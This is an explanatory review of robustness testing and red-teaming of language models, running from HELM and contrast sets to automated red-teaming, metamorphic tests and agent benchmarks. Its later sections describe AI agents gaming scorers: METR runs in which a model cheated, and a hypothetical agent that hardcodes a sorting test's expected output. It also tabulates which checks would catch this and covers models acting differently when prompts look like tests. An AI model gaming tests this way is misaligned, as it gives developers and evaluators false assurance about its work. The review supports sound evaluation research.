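*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 language models on 16 core scenarios, each a combination of a task, a kind of text and a language. Its benchmark, HELM, scores each model on robustness as well as accuracy. Percy Liang had co-written the 2017 attack on SQuAD systems, which the HELM paper cites along with CheckList, contrast sets and Belinkov and Bisk's work on misspellings.

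Liang and colleagues tested for oversensitivity by making small changes that should not affect the answer, such as typos, common misspellings and different capitalization. A model's score on each item is its lowest score on any version of that item. They did this for text classification, question answering and information retrieval, but not for long generated texts, because it is hard to say how the reference answer should change. They measured fairness in the same way, by altering dialect and words for race and gender.

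Testing for overstability was harder because no general program could edit an item and work out the new correct answer. Liang and colleagues therefore reused Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets for BoolQ and IMDB and kept only the edits that change the answer. This limited the test to two of the 16 core scenarios.

Typos and similar changes greatly reduced some models' accuracy. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had the third-highest accuracy on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, but its score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% with these changes. Overall, though, the more accurate models were also more robust. Liang and colleagues suspect that this correlation is partly due to how they measured robustness. A model that gets an item wrong as written will usually get at least one altered version wrong too, so the worst-case score tends to follow accuracy.

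They also varied the worked examples in the prompt. Most models' scores hardly changed, but on one question-answering dataset OpenAI's davinci scored an F1 of 0.376 with one set of examples and 0.636 with another.

Liang and colleagues left out attacks that search for the most damaging edit, because these need too many queries. They also left out tests that people write against a model, which they considered relevant but difficult to scale. They put Adversarial NLI, Dynabench and red-teaming in this category.

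### From fooling classifiers to provoking chatbots

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) applied adversarial data collection to offensive language. People wrote messages to fool a classifier, and the researchers retrained it on the ones that succeeded, then repeated the process. These messages contained less profanity than existing datasets and were offensive because of figurative language, negation or facts the reader had to know. The retrained classifiers were harder to fool. Emily Dinan, who led this work, also co-wrote Adversarial NLI, which appeared the same year. The paper's title resembles that of the 2017 "Build It, Break It" shared task.

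The paper proposed extending the strategy to models that generate text. Testers of such a model don't start from a correct label, as the annotators for Adversarial NLI did, so someone has to judge each reply.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, cite Adversarial NLI, the dialogue-safety paper, CheckList, HateCheck and Jia and Liang's attack as work that relied on people to write the tests or the templates for them. They automated the process in three steps:

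1. A language model writes questions.
2. The chatbot under test answers them.
3. A classifier picks out the offensive replies.

The chatbot was a version of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Perez and colleagues trained the classifier on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset of conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots. Their automated method therefore still depended on adversarial data from people.

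The question-writing model produced 500,000 questions from only the prompt "List of questions to ask someone", and the classifier marked 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive. Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model whenever the chatbot's reply was offensive. This raised the rate to over 40%, but 78% of the new questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The rate had risen mainly because the model kept producing one kind of question. Bowman and Dahl had warned about a similar loss of coverage in benchmarks built from a model's errors.

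Penalizing the question-writing model more heavily for departing from its earlier questions produced a set about as varied and difficult as the human-written one. Human-written and machine-written questions still exposed different failures. The human-written questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with 2.3% for those from simple prompting and at most 19% for those from reinforcement learning.

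Perez and colleagues also cite HotFlip, but mainly to distinguish their work from it. They wanted well-formed questions that a user might ask, whereas changing a seemingly random letter does little to show when a chatbot will cause harm.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which Ethan Perez also co-wrote, the AI company Anthropic returned to human testers and released 38,961 of their attacks. The paper compared four types of model in three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies people prefer, became harder to attack successfully as they grew. The other three types, which included a plain language model and one only prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, showed no such trend.

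### Rewording tasks for models and "agents"

CheckList's invariance and directional tests are metamorphic tests, since they compare a system's outputs on related inputs. In *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a software-testing researcher describes how his group searched 1,024 papers for rules for such tests and extracted 191, covering 24 language tasks. Under one rule, swapping two entities in an asymmetrical relation should reverse the predicted relation. This swap resembles the subject-object swaps in HANS.

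*LLMORPH* (2026) describes a tool that implements 36 of the rules. The group used it to run about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes-2. The cause of a failed test may lie in the model's training, so the failure doesn't lead a developer to a faulty line of code.

The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) lists autonomous agents among the systems that metamorphic tests suit. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) cite CheckList as a predecessor and present their study as a test of "reasoning agents". However, their models only answered a prompt to solve a problem step by step, and had no tools and no environment to act in.

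They took 19 science and mathematics problems and produced eight versions of each. One was the original. Others paraphrased it, reordered its facts, made it longer or shorter, or placed it in an academic or business setting. The last version added a contrast with another scenario. De Zarzà and colleagues scored each answer by the cosine similarity between its sentence representation and that of a reference solution, and called an answer stable if rewording changed this score by less than 0.05:

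| Model | Average score | Average change | Stable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 0.086 | 50.7% |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 0.109 | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.529 | 0.072 | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.514 | 0.049 | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.470 | 0.107 | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 0.211 | 27.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 0.143 | 64.5% |

De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that within a model family, larger models are less robust, but only the Qwen3 pair clearly fits this pattern. The larger gpt-oss model was more stable on both measures, and the larger Hermes model had more stable answers but a larger average change.

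Adding contrasts lowered every model's average score, by 0.088 to 0.449. The drop resembles the effect of Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, although de Zarzà and colleagues concede that the contrasts do not strictly preserve the meaning.

All of these results are uncertain because they were scored by similarity, which is a poor measure of correctness. A solution with one wrong number can be worded almost exactly like the correct one. De Zarzà and colleagues also ran each version only once, at a setting where a model can answer the same prompt differently, so they can't separate the effect of rewording from chance.

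*JevBench* (Feng, 2026), which cites CheckList, avoids the problem of comparing wordings by testing models that return probabilities for fixed answers, such as whether a customer wants a refund. One of its 50 rules is that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. If a model gives 0.80 to "the customer asks for a refund" and 0.25 to its negation, the sum is off by 0.05, which is just within the tolerance.

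Feng ran 12,000 tests on each of 21 models. Their overall scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100, but none scored above 32.5 on the rules about negation. Feng also reports accuracy, because a program that ignored the text and gave every answer the same probability scored 89.4, higher than any model.

Feng's models are not agents either, and *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why an agent needs more than a test of its model. Ordinary code passes information between the model, its tools and the user, and a formatting error in that code can produce a faulty prompt and then a faulty answer. Developers can test the code with conventional software tests, but they also have to test how errors spread from one part to another.

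### Scores earned the wrong way, then and now

Tests of agents have given researchers new reasons to distrust high scores. In July 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, and estimated that about 30% of its public tasks are broken. A broken task is more like a mislabelled test item than an annotation artifact. If 30 of 100 tasks rejected every correct solution, a programmer who solved every task correctly would score 70%, and an agent that scored 80% must have passed at least ten tasks with incorrect solutions.

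Cheating by a model can distort a test result even when the tasks are sound. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time skilled people need) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The scoring rule changed the estimate by a factor of about 24, more than most differences between models would.

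The old shortcuts worked differently. A classifier trained on SNLI in 2018 learned that "nobody" suggests contradiction. At test time it received two sentences and returned a label, without access to the correct one.

An agent can open files and run commands while it works on a task. Suppose a developer asks it to write a sorting function, and it finds a test that checks only the list 3, 1, 2. It can pass the test by writing a function that always returns 1, 2, 3. The task description need not contain an accidental cue, because the agent gets the answer from the test. Training may still have taught the agent to look for such opportunities, for instance by rewarding it whenever a test passed.

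Researchers designed the older checks for models that could not do this, so only some of them would still detect it:

| Check | Would it detect an agent that exploits the scorer? |
|---|---|
| Partial-input baseline on the task description | No, because the description may contain no clue. |
| New tasks of the same kind | Not if the agent can also reach their scorers. |
| Rewording the task | No, because the agent can pass every version in the same way. |
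| Editing the task so that the correct solution changes | Only if the agent reuses an old answer and cannot read the new scorer. |
| Red-teaming | Sometimes, if testers create opportunities to cheat and read the record of what the agent did. |

Rewording is the most misleading of these checks, because an agent that cheats every time would look perfectly robust. Any behavioral test relies on judging the output, and here the agent has interfered with that judgment. A researcher has to inspect the agent's actions or check its work with tests it could not access.

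Researchers can apply the logic of contrast sets to agents by editing the environment instead of the text. An agent would do the same tasks with and without access to the scorer. If it passed much more often with access, the scorer probably helped it. Researchers can also adapt the partial-input baseline by giving an agent the scorer but no task description. Passing would show that the scorer contains enough information to earn the score, but not that an agent given the full task would use it.

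### Does it matter if a prompt sounds like a test?

A model might also behave differently because the wording of a prompt suggests an evaluation. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) investigated this by giving one small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same kinds of task in evaluation-style and everyday wording, at medium and high reasoning settings. The paper cites Dynabench and work by Perez and colleagues, and its design resembles CheckList's invariance tests.

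On mathematics problems, with 50 runs per condition, the evaluation-style prompts made the model's reasoning about 300 to 360 characters longer. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points at the medium setting and 12 at the high one. The larger gain is only six runs and could be due to chance. The share of replies that gave only the answer fell by about 40 percentage points.

In a code-repair test with 19 runs per condition, the evaluation-style wording at the high setting raised the share of replies in the required format by 26 percentage points, or five runs, but did not change the share whose repairs passed the checks. Ahmed and colleagues put Urdu headings on the evaluation-style mathematics prompts. Accuracy was 8 points higher than with everyday English prompts at the medium setting, but 13 points lower at the high setting.

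Ahmed and colleagues interpret these changes as signs of "evaluation awareness", but their evaluation-style mathematics prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the everyday ones asked only for the answer. A model that simply followed its instructions would write more in response to the evaluation-style prompts and give a bare answer less often. To isolate the effect of a suspected test, the two prompts would have to differ only in whether they mention an evaluation.
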